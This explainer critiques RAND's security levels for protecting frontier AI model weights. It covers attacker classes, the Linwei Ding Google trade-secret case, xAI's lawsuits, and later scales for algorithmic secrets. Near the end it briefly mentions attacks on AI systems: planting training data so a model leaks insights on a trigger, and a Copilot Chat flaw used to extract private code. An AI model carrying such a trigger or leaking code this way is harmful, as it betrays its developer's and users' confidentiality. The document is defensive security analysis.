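# Criticisms of RAND's security levels as the AI industry's reference standard

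## What RAND's security levels cover and what they leave out

RAND's security levels are a five-step scale for how well an AI developer protects its most advanced models against theft. The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, published the scale in May 2024. AI developers have since cited it in their frontier safety frameworks, which are their policies on what safeguards they will put in place as their models grow more capable. A developer at SL1, the lowest level, can keep out amateurs, while one at SL5, the highest, can plausibly claim to hold off most of the strongest states' top-priority operations.

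The scale concerns one asset, the model's weights. The AI model behind a chatbot is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts gradually until the model performs well. To run the model, a step engineers call inference, the developer passes a user's input through the weights to compute an output. RAND's *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024), the newsletter that announced the scale on 30 May, described the weights as representing everything a model has learned. Anyone who obtains a copy can run the model on their own hardware, without the developer's filters and monitoring.

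An AI company has things worth stealing besides its model weights. Its researchers hold algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to build. A competitor can also use distillation, which means asking the finished model a great many questions and training its own model on the answers. This doesn't require breaking into the company's computers. Much of the argument over RAND's levels is about how far a scale designed for weights can apply to these other losses.

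### Why the authors chose weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for covering only weights. The first is that the weights hold the value of nearly everything a developer has spent. To build a comparable model from scratch, a rival needs the computing power (the paper cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra), the training data, and the algorithmic improvements the developer made along the way. A thief who has the weights can skip all of that. He needs hardware to run the model, which the paper estimates would cost under half a US cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). He also needs to know the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but the paper suggests he might be able to infer it from the stolen file.

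RAND also judged weights easier to guard than a model's architecture or training data. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many of her colleagues need to know it too. Training data often come from public web pages or commercial sellers, so the developer never had exclusive control of them. The weights of a frontier model, by contrast, fill terabytes, and most people who work with the model don't need direct access to them because they can use it through an interface that doesn't expose the file.

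Much of the protection RAND (2024) proposes depends on model weights being large. One suggested safeguard is a server that holds the weights and lets approved researchers run any code, so long as its output stays below a fixed rate, for example 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate the server would emit about 3.5 gigabytes in a year, roughly a third of one per cent of a one-terabyte model, but a page of plain text describing a new training trick would be out in about half a minute. RAND acknowledges some of the method's limits. A thief might settle for a compressed copy with four bits per weight, or for a quarter of the file, and the whole approach might stop working if much smaller models became dangerous.

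The second reason, tractability, explains why a security team might start with weights, but it doesn't show that ideas are worth less to a thief. The argument from concentration also depends on who is stealing. For someone who wants to misuse the current model, the weights are nearly all that matters, but a rival laboratory that has its own data centres and is focused on the next model might well prefer the methods.

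### Five classes of attacker, five levels

Nevo and colleagues rank attacking operations in five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and define each security level by the class it should stop.

| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Infrastructure and access at the start | Goal of the matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | None | SL1: can likely thwart them |
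| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access to the target | SL2: can likely thwart most of them |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure without access; an insider has far fewer resources but significant access | SL3: can likely thwart them |
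| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | SL4: can likely thwart most of them |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of them |

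These classes are thresholds along a continuum, and the steps between them are uneven. The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2, then a hundredfold, then tenfold, then a hundredfold again. Each class includes the abilities of the classes below it. The names are only illustrations, and the definitions take precedence, so a criminal group with the means in the OC4 row would belong in OC4.

Ranking attackers on a single scale that combines money, skill, time and access puts very different attackers in the same class, most clearly at OC3. That class includes both a disgruntled researcher with no budget and a gang of ten with a million dollars to spend. RAND grouped them because a solid defence against either takes a comparable investment, but it admits that the measures overlap only partly. As a result, the security levels don't account for insiders until SL3. A company could meet SL2 without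 having planned for a dishonest employee, although RAND describes insiders as one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2.

RAND's report judged that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024, and that standard products and practices could not defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Some of the necessary measures did not yet exist and might take around five years to develop, and a company would probably need help from national security agencies to put all of them in place.

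### How RAND built the scale

The scale is based mainly on interviews with 32 experts (31, according to the report's concluding chapter). Six worked on information security for national security agencies, and six were prominent in the information security industry. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Four were independent AI experts who had worked at such organisations, and two specialised in insider threats. More than half were therefore current or former insiders at the companies whose security was in question. Insiders have the relevant knowledge, but relying on them also gave people whose work the measures would slow down a large say in choosing those measures.

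From these conversations and from published sources the authors compiled 38 attack vectors, each a way of getting at the weights. They sorted them into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- AI-specific attacks
- non-trivial access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
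- unauthorised physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

RAND normally listed an attack vector only if there was evidence that it had been used in practice. Without such evidence, a vector could still be included if most of the experts who commented on it considered it new but likely, or if several attested to cases that never became public.

RAND then scored every attack vector from 1 to 5 for how feasible it is for each class of attacker. A 1 means that a single operation has up to a 20 per cent chance of success, and each further point raises that range by 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 per cent. The hypothetical target is an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection. An attack counts as a success if it directly advances the attacker towards the weights, even if more steps remain.

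The authors used the scores to guide their choice of safeguards. A measure against a given attack vector goes into the lowest security level whose attackers can use that vector, which in practice means a score above 1. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 and 4 for OC3, so under this rule defences against bribed employees begin at SL3, where the authors first ask for an insider threat programme. An armed break-in scores 1 up to OC3 and 2 for OC4, so defences against it begin at SL4. The authors also considered how measures interact and where a system needs redundancy, and they revised the lists over several rounds with the experts.

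The cut-off does not account for repeated attempts. A vector with a 15 per cent chance of success counts as infeasible, yet ten independent attempts at those odds have about an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. *Securing AI Model Weights* notes that repeated attempts raise the overall likelihood, but its scores describe one operation against one target.

The scores are also less precise than they look. Nevo and colleagues describe them as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The experts agreed fairly well about the three weaker classes of attacker but much less about the two strongest, which are the ones that matter for SL4 and SL5. The number of vectors that only states are likely to manage also varies within RAND's report, from eight in one chapter to nine in the table and about a dozen in the summary.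 None of this is damning in a first attempt at the subject, but it would be odd to treat a benchmark derived from such scores as precise.

### A level's goal and its benchmark

Each level has a goal and a benchmark, which are easy to confuse. The goal is for the system to stop a certain class of attacker. The benchmark is a list of concrete measures that RAND estimates to be the minimum needed to meet that goal. Each benchmark includes everything in the ones below it.

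The following are examples of the measures at each level. At SL1, the company installs software updates on its devices within about two weeks and encrypts the weights. At SL2, it keeps the weights only on servers, never on laptops, and staff who access anything sensitive must log in with a hardware security key. At SL3, even authorised staff cannot read the weights directly, and two independent layers of security protect them. SL4 calls for four such layers, output limits built into the hardware, and confidential computing, which protects data inside the processor during computation. SL5 calls for eight layers and for keeping the weights on a completely isolated network except in production use.

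A company could implement every measure on the SL3 list and still lose its weights to a criminal gang through a weakness that nobody had anticipated in 2024. Another company could stop the same gang with somewhat different measures. RAND acknowledges that the best measures for a given organisation may differ from the benchmark, and that the list serves mainly to show whether a company falls short of what experts would expect across the board. The claim "we are at SL4" is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that the company can stop most standard operations by leading intelligence services, or only that it has implemented the listed measures. The first is what matters, but it is very hard to verify. An auditor can check the second, but the listed measures may not be enough to stop those operations.

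The experts disagreed more about the benchmarks for higher levels. They largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2 and differed on details at SL3. For the top two levels, opinions ranged from thinking the SL3 list would already suffice against every attacker to thinking no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should be allowed access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

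RAND's report sets fixed security levels, whereas general guides such as the Cybersecurity Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, have moved away from them and let each organisation define its own needs. The report considers that approach reasonable for a firm that risks only its own money. But when a theft could harm the wider public, it argues, outsiders need a common measure, because companies left to themselves can reach very different ideas of what counts as secure. It also warns that an overly prescriptive framework can draw attention away from an organisation's particular needs and towards a ready-made list.

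### The edges of the scope

Nevo and colleagues restrict the report to the theft, copying or mimicry of the weights of frontier models. They say plainly what they leave out:

- the confidentiality of the model architecture, the training data and the source code
- the integrity of the model (nobody has tampered with it) and its availability (it keeps running)
- the misuse of legitimate APIs, the interfaces through which customers send requests to a model
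- plans for limiting the harm once someone has copied a model out of the company's systems

The RAND report calls all of these important but outside its scope. It also leaves out what governments and the wider research community could do, and models whose weights the developer has already made public, since guarding one copy of those weights achieves nothing. Its list of attack vectors excludes training data poisoning, and prompt injection (hidden instructions in a model's input) unless it leads to code execution.

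The scope chapter of *Securing AI Model Weights* does not list algorithmic secrets separately. It mentions algorithmic improvements as one of the ingredients that go into the weights, but the report excludes source code and architecture choices, and much of the knowledge behind those improvements is in them. Within the research environment, the report focuses on work with large trained models and leaves out research on smaller ones, where people often try new methods first.

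In practice, the security levels still protect some of what they exclude. Every benchmark has a section on the network and on sensitive assets other than weights, and the access controls at SL1 already cover the codebase. If a company moved from SL1 to SL3, its source code would be harder to steal, because patched software, strong logins and monitored staff protect whatever is on the network. The measures that rely on the large file size of the weights, such as the slow server described above, do not carry over to these other assets.

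It is not entirely clear whether RAND's security levels cover distillation. RAND lists it among the AI-specific attack vectors, next to model extraction, in which an attacker works out some or all of the weights from the model's answers to many queries. The word "mimicry" in the statement of scope seems to be there to cover such attacks. But people who distil a model usually do so through a legitimate API, and RAND excludes guarding against the misuse of legitimate APIs. The most natural reading is that RAND covers distillation as a way of obtaining a functional equivalent of the weights, but excludes other abuse of customer access.

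RAND gave both vectors low scores. Distillation gets 1 for OC1 and OC2, 2 for OC3 and OC4, and 3 for OC5. Extraction gets 1 for OC1 through OC3, 2 for OC4, and 3 for OC5. RAND also noted that the nature of both attacks could change very rapidly. Experts' views of extraction ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible, although by then researchers had recovered one component, the embedding matrix, from several OpenAI models through ordinary API access. The report lists few countermeasures. SL3 includes a cap on queries from one set of credentials and the blocking of suspicious queries, SL4 includes some reworking of outputs, and SL5 includes constant response times. RAND rated AI-specific defences of this kind as less reliable than most other measures in the report.

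RAND's 38 attack vectors also include side-channel attacks, in which an eavesdropper infers secrets from traces such as power use, sound or radio emissions. *Securing AI Model Weights* notes that many people consider it infeasible to extract a whole frontier model this way, because the file is so large and the channel so slow. Its main concern is instead the leak of a small item, such as a decryption key, that would give an attacker access to the weights. A side channel that exposes a customer's conversation but doesn't help anyone reach the weights is also outside the analysis.

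*Securing AI Model Weights* covers unreleased models more clearly than some criticism implies. It lists five environments in which a developer must protect a model: training, research, internal deployment, public deployment through an API, and installation on another organisation's premises. A model used only inside the company is therefore within scope, and its weights need protection like any others. The narrower omission is what people might do with such a model through the access they already have.

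### From report to reference

RAND states that its security level benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and should inform security teams' decisions without overriding them. In the summary, Nevo and colleagues add that the levels themselves are not for use as a standard. They expected the benchmarks to need correction over time and called the whole report a first step. The levels relate security measures to likely results but do not determine how much security a given model needs. The report calls the benchmarks "preliminary", a word that also appears in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a short account of the report by Irregular, the company that co-author Dan Lahav heads.

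Companies nevertheless had good reason to adopt the levels. By the end of 2023 Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI a first version of its Preparedness Framework, both of which tie a model's capabilities to safeguards. Such policies often named the attackers that a model should withstand, but in RAND's view they had not yet defined concrete plans for security measures. RAND presented its work as a way to give developers and policymakers a shared language, and offered the levels as a rough blueprint that companies might consider following. Google DeepMind and other developers took up the levels, and labels such as "SL3" became a convenient way to state a security commitment. RAND has since published a separate scale for algorithmic insights. Each objection to the levels therefore raises the question of whether the fault lies in RAND's 2024 report or in the later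 use of a scale for weights as a general standard for AI security.

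## Thefts and leaks of AI know-how in which no weights were taken

One objection to RAND's levels is that a developer can lose valuable knowledge even if no one takes its weights. Two American legal disputes illustrate this. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing designs for the company's AI supercomputers. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accuses one of its former engineers of stealing secrets about its chatbot Grok to take to OpenAI, but it has proved much less.

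### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains and runs AI models. The largest models do not fit on a single chip, so engineers link thousands of chips into a cluster and divide the work among them. Doing this well can cut training time from years to weeks. Ding copied Google's internal documentation on how to do it, which he had access to through his job.

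The US Department of Justice's announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, lists what the stolen documents described, and the list does not include model weights. The documents covered Google's Tensor Processing Units (AI chips the company designs itself), its systems of graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine.

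Prosecutors cited more than 500 files when they first charged Ding in March 2024, and by February 2025 the Department of Justice put the number above 1,000. The Wire China, a news outlet that covered the trial in detail, reported a total of more than 14,000 pages, including 4,374 screenshots. Prosecutors claimed that 2,425 of the pages contained trade secrets.

Ding used his existing access to open documents on Google's intranet, copied text or took screenshots, and saved them in the Apple Notes app on his company laptop. He then turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. He uploaded the first batch, of 129 files, on 21 May 2022 and continued for about a year. According to the Department of Justice's announcement of the first charges, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, this method got the material past Google's data loss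 prevention systems, which look for confidential data leaving the company. A member of Google's security team explained at the trial that the software relied on clues such as a document's author or the internal folder it came from, and that copying and pasting removed them.

Meanwhile, Ding was preparing to leave Google. In June 2022 a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for large AI clusters. That November he presented the company in Beijing at an event run by the Chinese start-up incubator MiraclePlus. In his slides, he claimed that his team had developed Google's platform for tens of thousands of chips and proposed to "replicate and upgrade it".

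Google missed several chances to catch Ding. While he was in China, an intern swiped his badge at a Google building at his request, and nobody noticed that his laptop was connecting from another country. In early December 2023 the security team noticed that he had uploaded 66 files to a personal account. An investigator called Ding, who denied that he was looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents. The investigator closed the case. Google staff searched his laptop's activity logs and found the rest only after someone outside the company told Google about the presentation in Beijing later that month. Google suspended his network access within about an hour of the tip but did not lock the laptop until the next morning, by which time he had deleted thousands of the PDFs.

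The jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intend or know that a foreign government will benefit. In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand. Ding sought state-owned customers and applied to a Shanghai talent programme in late 2023, but this was months after the copying he was charged with. According to the judge's order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), nothing in the trial evidence connected the people Ding worked with in China to the state.

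On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to about a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding is appealing his conviction, as MLex noted in *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the government is appealing the espionage acquittal. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. China expressed "firm opposition" to the sanctions, the Associated Press reported in *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, but The Wire China reports that Ding signed an agreement in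 November 2023 that gave MiraclePlus 7 per cent of his company.

### xAI's suits against a former engineer and OpenAI

xAI's dispute began with something much more ordinary, an engineer who wanted to change employers. In August 2025 the company sued Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer, and alleged that he had admitted stealing trade secrets about Grok to bring with him to OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI too. It claimed that its rival had poached several employees and encouraged them to take confidential information, including source code.

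Judge Rita Lin has dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI twice. In February 2026 she wrote that xAI had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). In March xAI made new allegations about how OpenAI had recruited Li. Lin rejected those in June and ruled out another attempt. In her view xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* adds that Lin considered questions about a candidate's past projects a routine part of hiring.

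These rulings concern OpenAI's conduct and do not decide whether Li took anything. His admission is still only xAI's allegation in a separate suit, so the case is not a proven theft. It better illustrates how hard it can be to tell a leak of secrets from normal staff moves between rival laboratories.

### Which of RAND's measures would have mattered

The measures that RAND designed for weights would not have stopped Ding. Keeping weights on servers, as SL2 requires, does not protect design documents that engineers read on their laptops. A hardware security key, another SL2 measure, stops a stranger who has stolen a password, but Ding logged in as himself. Confidential computing, an SL4 measure, protects data inside the processor, but he was copying text off a screen.

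Limits on how fast data can leave a server would not have helped either, even if Google had put them on its intranet. At roughly 3 kilobytes a page, the plain text of 14,000 pages could leave in less than five days at the 400 kilobytes an hour in RAND's example. Screenshots take up more space than text, but Ding had a year to transfer the material.

An insider threat programme, which RAND first asks for at SL3, had a much better chance of stopping Ding. He matches RAND's description of an OC3 insider, someone with significant access and few resources. Such a programme can combine signs that look harmless separately, here the uploads to a personal account, the badge and laptop on different continents, and an undisclosed second job. Google had data on the first two, but the problem was picking out the few events that mattered. Its systems recorded about three trillion data points a day on employee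 activity, and the software that tracked uploads and downloads logged six million events a day.

Google's experience also shows why having the listed security measures in place is not enough. The company already had monitoring software, investigators and access controls, and its intranet refused Ding some of the documents he tried to open after he announced his resignation. An auditor could have confirmed that these measures existed, yet Ding went undetected for about nineteen months after his first upload. RAND itself acknowledges this gap between a level's benchmark and its goal. It would be unfair to call the case a failure of SL3, however, because Google could not have been working to a scale that RAND published only after Ding's arrest.

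Stricter limits on who could read which documents might have reduced how much Ding took. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's later report on protecting methods, makes this kind of compartmentalisation its central principle. But Ding's job was cluster software, so he would probably have kept access to a good part of what he took.

None of these controls covers what an engineer remembers. In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked Ding over WeChat about Google's intranet, suggested that he tell the company's software group about it, and asked whether any confidentiality requirements applied. Ding answered that they covered the documents but not the knowledge once a person has left the job. Lin's ruling in the xAI case protects an employer who asks applicants about their past work, though it does not endorse Ding's view. A system that monitors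 uploads might have caught Li if he copied files, but it could not have stopped departing employees from using what they had learned.

### How far the evidence goes

Both cases came to light, so they are a poor guide to how AI know-how usually leaks. Google discovered the scale of Ding's theft because he promoted himself on stage in Beijing and somebody told the company. By then he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to China for 7 January 2024. If he had skipped the presentation, he might well have left without anyone checking the logs. Court records also overrepresent insiders, because a company can identify them and a court can reach them. If a foreign intelligence service had copied the same pages from outside, there might never have been a trial.

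Ding's case is therefore poor evidence about the top of RAND's scale, although people have used it that way. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a cross-industry task force on SL5, cited the theft while arguing that frontier developers are not protected against a state that makes them a priority target. That may be true, but a theft by a mid-level engineer using a notes app is weak support for it. The theft points to a gap lower on the scale. Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were then finishing SL2 and working towards SL3. At a company that has got no further than SL2, a dishonest employee endangers the weights as well as the designs.

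Nobody has measured what Ding gained from the files. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he forwarded them to anyone or that he opened the notes after uploading them, although he downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023. The nearest thing to a disclosure was a product video he submitted to MiraclePlus. Prosecutors alleged that in it he was explaining technology Google had built. An expert witness for the defence found it "very implausible" that anyone could replicate all or part of Google's system from the 105 documents at issue.

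Some evidence beyond the arguments made in court fits that view. In 2021 or early 2022, a recruiter passed on one Chinese company's concern that Google's infrastructure was so distinctive that its engineers might not adapt elsewhere. In April 2023, the investment firm Sinovation Ventures turned down Ding and his partner because their pitch left out too many technical points. Zhisuan is now defunct, according to Ding's lawyers. Ding mainly advertised his experience at Google, which he would have had without copying any documents. But a well-funded laboratory that already ran large clusters might have learned far more from the same documents than a start-up with two full-time employees.

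The documents are also only loosely "algorithmic secrets", since they mostly describe chips, networks and the software that manages them. Thiergart said that a secret can be just a couple of lines of code. Software that watches for unusual uploads has a reasonable chance of detecting 1,200 documents, but very little chance with a few lines.

Controls on weights would not have protected Google's designs, as the objection says, but RAND's SL3 benchmark already includes a more relevant defence, an insider-threat programme. Its value against such a theft depends largely on whom a company applies it to. A developer that commits to "SL3 for model weights" might run the programme only for people who can access the weights, which could leave out an engineer who writes cluster software. Extending it to all technical staff would close that gap without a new set of security levels. It would do much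 less to protect a short piece of code, or a method that an engineer remembers and takes to her next job.

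## Separate security levels for algorithmic secrets

A developer could give algorithmic secrets their own security levels instead of extending its weight controls to more staff. There are now two such scales. Dean (2025) proposed the first in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, which is a detailed scenario of how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues proposed the second in the report that RAND published on 20 July 2026. Before either was proposed, Situational Awareness' *lock down the labs*, an essay written a couple of months after Ding's arrest, had named weights and algorithmic secrets as the two most important assets for developers to guard.

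### Dean's two scales

Dean kept RAND's five classes of attacker but split each security level into a weight security level (WSL), which covers theft of the weights, and a secrets security level (SSL), which covers theft of recent algorithmic secrets. A developer at WSL3 has a 95 per cent chance of stopping an OC3 operation that tries to steal its frontier model's weights in under two months. At SSL3, it has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the same class of attacker from taking more than 1 kilobyte (KB), or roughly 160 words, of its most important 10 KB of secrets. Those secrets are the most useful plain text or code from the past month.

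The 95 per cent figure makes these levels stricter than RAND's, especially at the top. RAND's SL5 requires only a plausible claim, so a company could meet it without meeting Dean's WSL5. This difference is easy to miss because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also use "WSL", but as a new name for RAND's 2024 levels.

Dean's table of how fast a thief would have to copy the weights doesn't always fit the two-month limit. For December 2025, it lists a 4-terabyte model and a rate of 1 terabyte a month, so copying the weights would take four months. This hardly affects the argument, but it suggests the numbers are rough.

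The SSL definition usefully specifies how much loss is too much, but it would be hard to apply because someone would have to rank a month of research by usefulness before anybody knew which ideas would work. The size of a secret is also a poor guide to its value. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues included knowledge of what does not work under algorithmic insights when they analysed their discussions with experts. A warning that an expensive approach failed fits in one sentence and might save a rival months. The definition also covers only the past month, so losing a year-old technique that nobody else had found would not affect a developer's SSL.

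### Why a bandwidth limit protects only the weights

The best argument for separate scales is that algorithmic secrets can be much smaller than model weights, as RAND's slow server example already illustrated. Suppose a developer limits all traffic leaving its data centre to 1 megabit per second, which is slow even for a home connection. A model of 2 terabytes (TB), one of Dean's figures for late 2024, is 16 trillion bits and would take 16 million seconds to get out. That is about 185 days, three times the two months in the WSL definition. A 1-kilobyte secret is 8,000 bits and would get out in 8 milliseconds.

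A limit on the developer's outgoing traffic would have to be below 1 KB a month to protect algorithmic secrets as well. That is about one bit every five minutes, which is too little for anyone to send email.

Dean says that stealing secrets takes around a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights. The figures he gives, 1 KB and 2 TB, differ by a factor of two billion, which makes his point stronger.

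However, the comparison covers only transfer time. A thief has to find the right kilobyte among everything a company's researchers wrote that month, whereas the weights are an obvious target. An insider who can reach the servers might avoid the network and carry 2 TB out on a portable drive. Dean's model sizes assume one byte per weight, so a thief could transfer a copy compressed to four bits per weight in about 93 days. Dean warns in a footnote that the size difference alone doesn't justify rating secrets much lower than weights, because a company might put most of its extra effort into protecting secrets.

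### How many people know the secrets

A network limit can't contain algorithmic secrets, so their security depends largely on how many people know them. Dean considers people privileged if they have authorised access to more than a tenth of the month's top 20 KB of secrets (10 KB in another passage). Almost anyone in this group could single-handedly defeat the SSL standard by repeating a paragraph or two from memory. Dean made the following estimates in April 2025 for the leading American company, which the scenario calls OpenBrain.

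| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security level | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Secrets security level | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Staff with privileged access | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, spies or people under coercion | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The starting point for secrets is low because Dean thought they were easy to steal. A $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner or a phishing message aimed at one employee might have been enough. The first estimate of compromised staff, 0.5 per cent, is roughly the proportion of spies Dean gives for the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project.

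The last column is hard to reconcile with Dean's own evidence. In January 2025 he asked ten participants in a security forecasting session about a US government project with 200 top AI researchers, chosen to keep spies out. On average they gave a 51 per cent chance that at least one would be a spy or under coercion. If each researcher carries the same independent risk, that risk is about 0.36 per cent per person. A group of 2,000 would then almost certainly include a spy, and a group of 100 would still have a 30 per cent chance of one. To have a 95 per cent chance of no spy, the project could share its secrets with only 14 people. Dean expects AI surveillance of staff to improve these odds, and it may, but ten people's guesses are weak evidence for any of this.

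Eighteen months later, the early columns can be checked only against loose evidence. Thiergart informally estimated in 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2, which agrees with Dean's forecast of WSL2 for the end of that year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that most frontier developers might already have the measures they recommend at their two lowest levels. That is compatible with SSL2, but they did not audit any developers.

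The 2027 columns cover dates still in the future and follow the scenario's plot. China steals the leading American model early in 2027, the US government intervenes, and AI takes over so much of the research that the company can cut most people off from its secrets, reducing the number of privileged staff from 2,000 to 300 in four months. The people Dean polled were less confident about such rapid progress. They gave a 41.5 per cent chance that Stargate, OpenAI's planned data centre project, or a cluster of similar size would meet SL5 before 2028. Dean raised this estimate to fit the scenario's faster pace. The table is best read as an illustration of what SSL5 might demand, not as a prediction that developers are on course to reach it.

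### RAND's insight security levels

RAND's 2026 scale is a guide for security teams, so it focuses on what a developer should do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' definition of algorithmic insights includes ways of training a model, refining it afterwards and running it more efficiently, but excludes weights, raw data and anything already public. The insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, have the same goals as the 2024 levels but apply to insights instead of weights.

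The levels are based on a May 2025 workshop in San Francisco and follow-up interviews with eight experts. Twenty experts took part in the workshop, ten in person and ten by filling in worksheets. Eight were security engineers or security leaders, and three specialised in human intelligence. Only one was an expert in AI research and one in AI safety, which is a weakness because the main dispute about secrecy is how much it would hamper researchers. However, people attending the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, were later asked for comments.

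Readers cannot easily check how the experts reached their ratings. One chapter describes yes-or-no ratings that the authors converted to a five-point scale, while another describes ratings from 1 to 5. The authors refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix is about something else and contains no scores.

The experts considered 44 attack vectors. The paper lists 38 of them as inherited from the 2024 report, although distillation, which was on the old list, is missing from the new one. Three of the six new vectors involve watching or listening from outside the building, through a device planted inside it, or over somebody's shoulder. In another two, the secrets come from former employees or from staff whom a stranger draws out in conversation. In the last, an attacker plants training data that makes a model leak insights in response to a certain trigger.

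Most of these vectors would be a very slow way to steal weights, but they can be enough to steal an idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite experiments at 46 companies in 2016, in which hired testers tried to read sensitive information off screens and desks. The testers succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, about half the time within 15 minutes. The experts considered some vectors, including exposed passwords and former employees, feasible even for OC1 amateurs, because these vectors rely mainly on the defender's mistakes.

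The paper also raises concerns about AI coding assistants. A company may give its assistant access to the whole codebase, and the assistant may then suggest secret code to an engineer who isn't allowed to see it. In 2025 researchers showed that an attacker could use a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat, a widely used assistant, to extract source code from private projects.

### Dividing secrets into compartments

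Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the WSL2 rule that keeps weights off laptops has no equivalent for insights. They don't match particular safeguards to particular kinds of insight, because the same training recipe may exist as code, as a design document and in the memory of the people who wrote it. They also drop the 2024 report's separate treatment of five environments, because insights don't stay in any one of them. Their main safeguard is compartmentalisation, in which the developer divides its secrets into groups and lets each employee see only the groups that their job requires.

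| Level | How the developer divides its secrets | Examples of other new measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | It doesn't | Attack detection on important laptops and servers; internal test models kept off the public internet |
| ISL2 | Informally: teams share sensitive work only with people who need it | Encrypted disks; exit procedures for departing staff; protection for whistleblowers |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords, access lists and monitored transfers | No personal devices or USB drives; software that looks for unusual behaviour by staff |
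| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment | Two people needed to open the most sensitive material; soundproof rooms; strict rules on foreign travel |
| ISL5 | Separate facilities, staff and suppliers for the most sensitive compartments | Security-cleared staff; no remote work; possibly housing on site |

The paper illustrates the levels with an imaginary researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data. Another team has found a recipe that cuts the computing power needed for training, and she wants to know how well it works with different mixtures of data. At a company with no compartments, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read, and she saves it to her laptop. At ISL1 the company logs and encrypts the exchange, but she can still read the whole recipe, as can anyone who steals an employee's password.

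At ISL2 her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends only a summary that answers her question. At ISL3 the summary passes through a monitored channel, and the system raises an alert because nobody has sent anything between those two compartments before. At ISL4 two people must approve the request, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. At ISL5 she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two researchers in another building write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a physical device.

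At ISL2 and above, Dr Chen gets an answer to the question she asked, but she can't browse the recipe and notice something she hadn't thought to ask about. The example also assumes that the summary is safe to share. How a recipe responds to different data might itself be valuable to a rival, and the summary could easily contain more than the one kilobyte that Dean would allow to leak.

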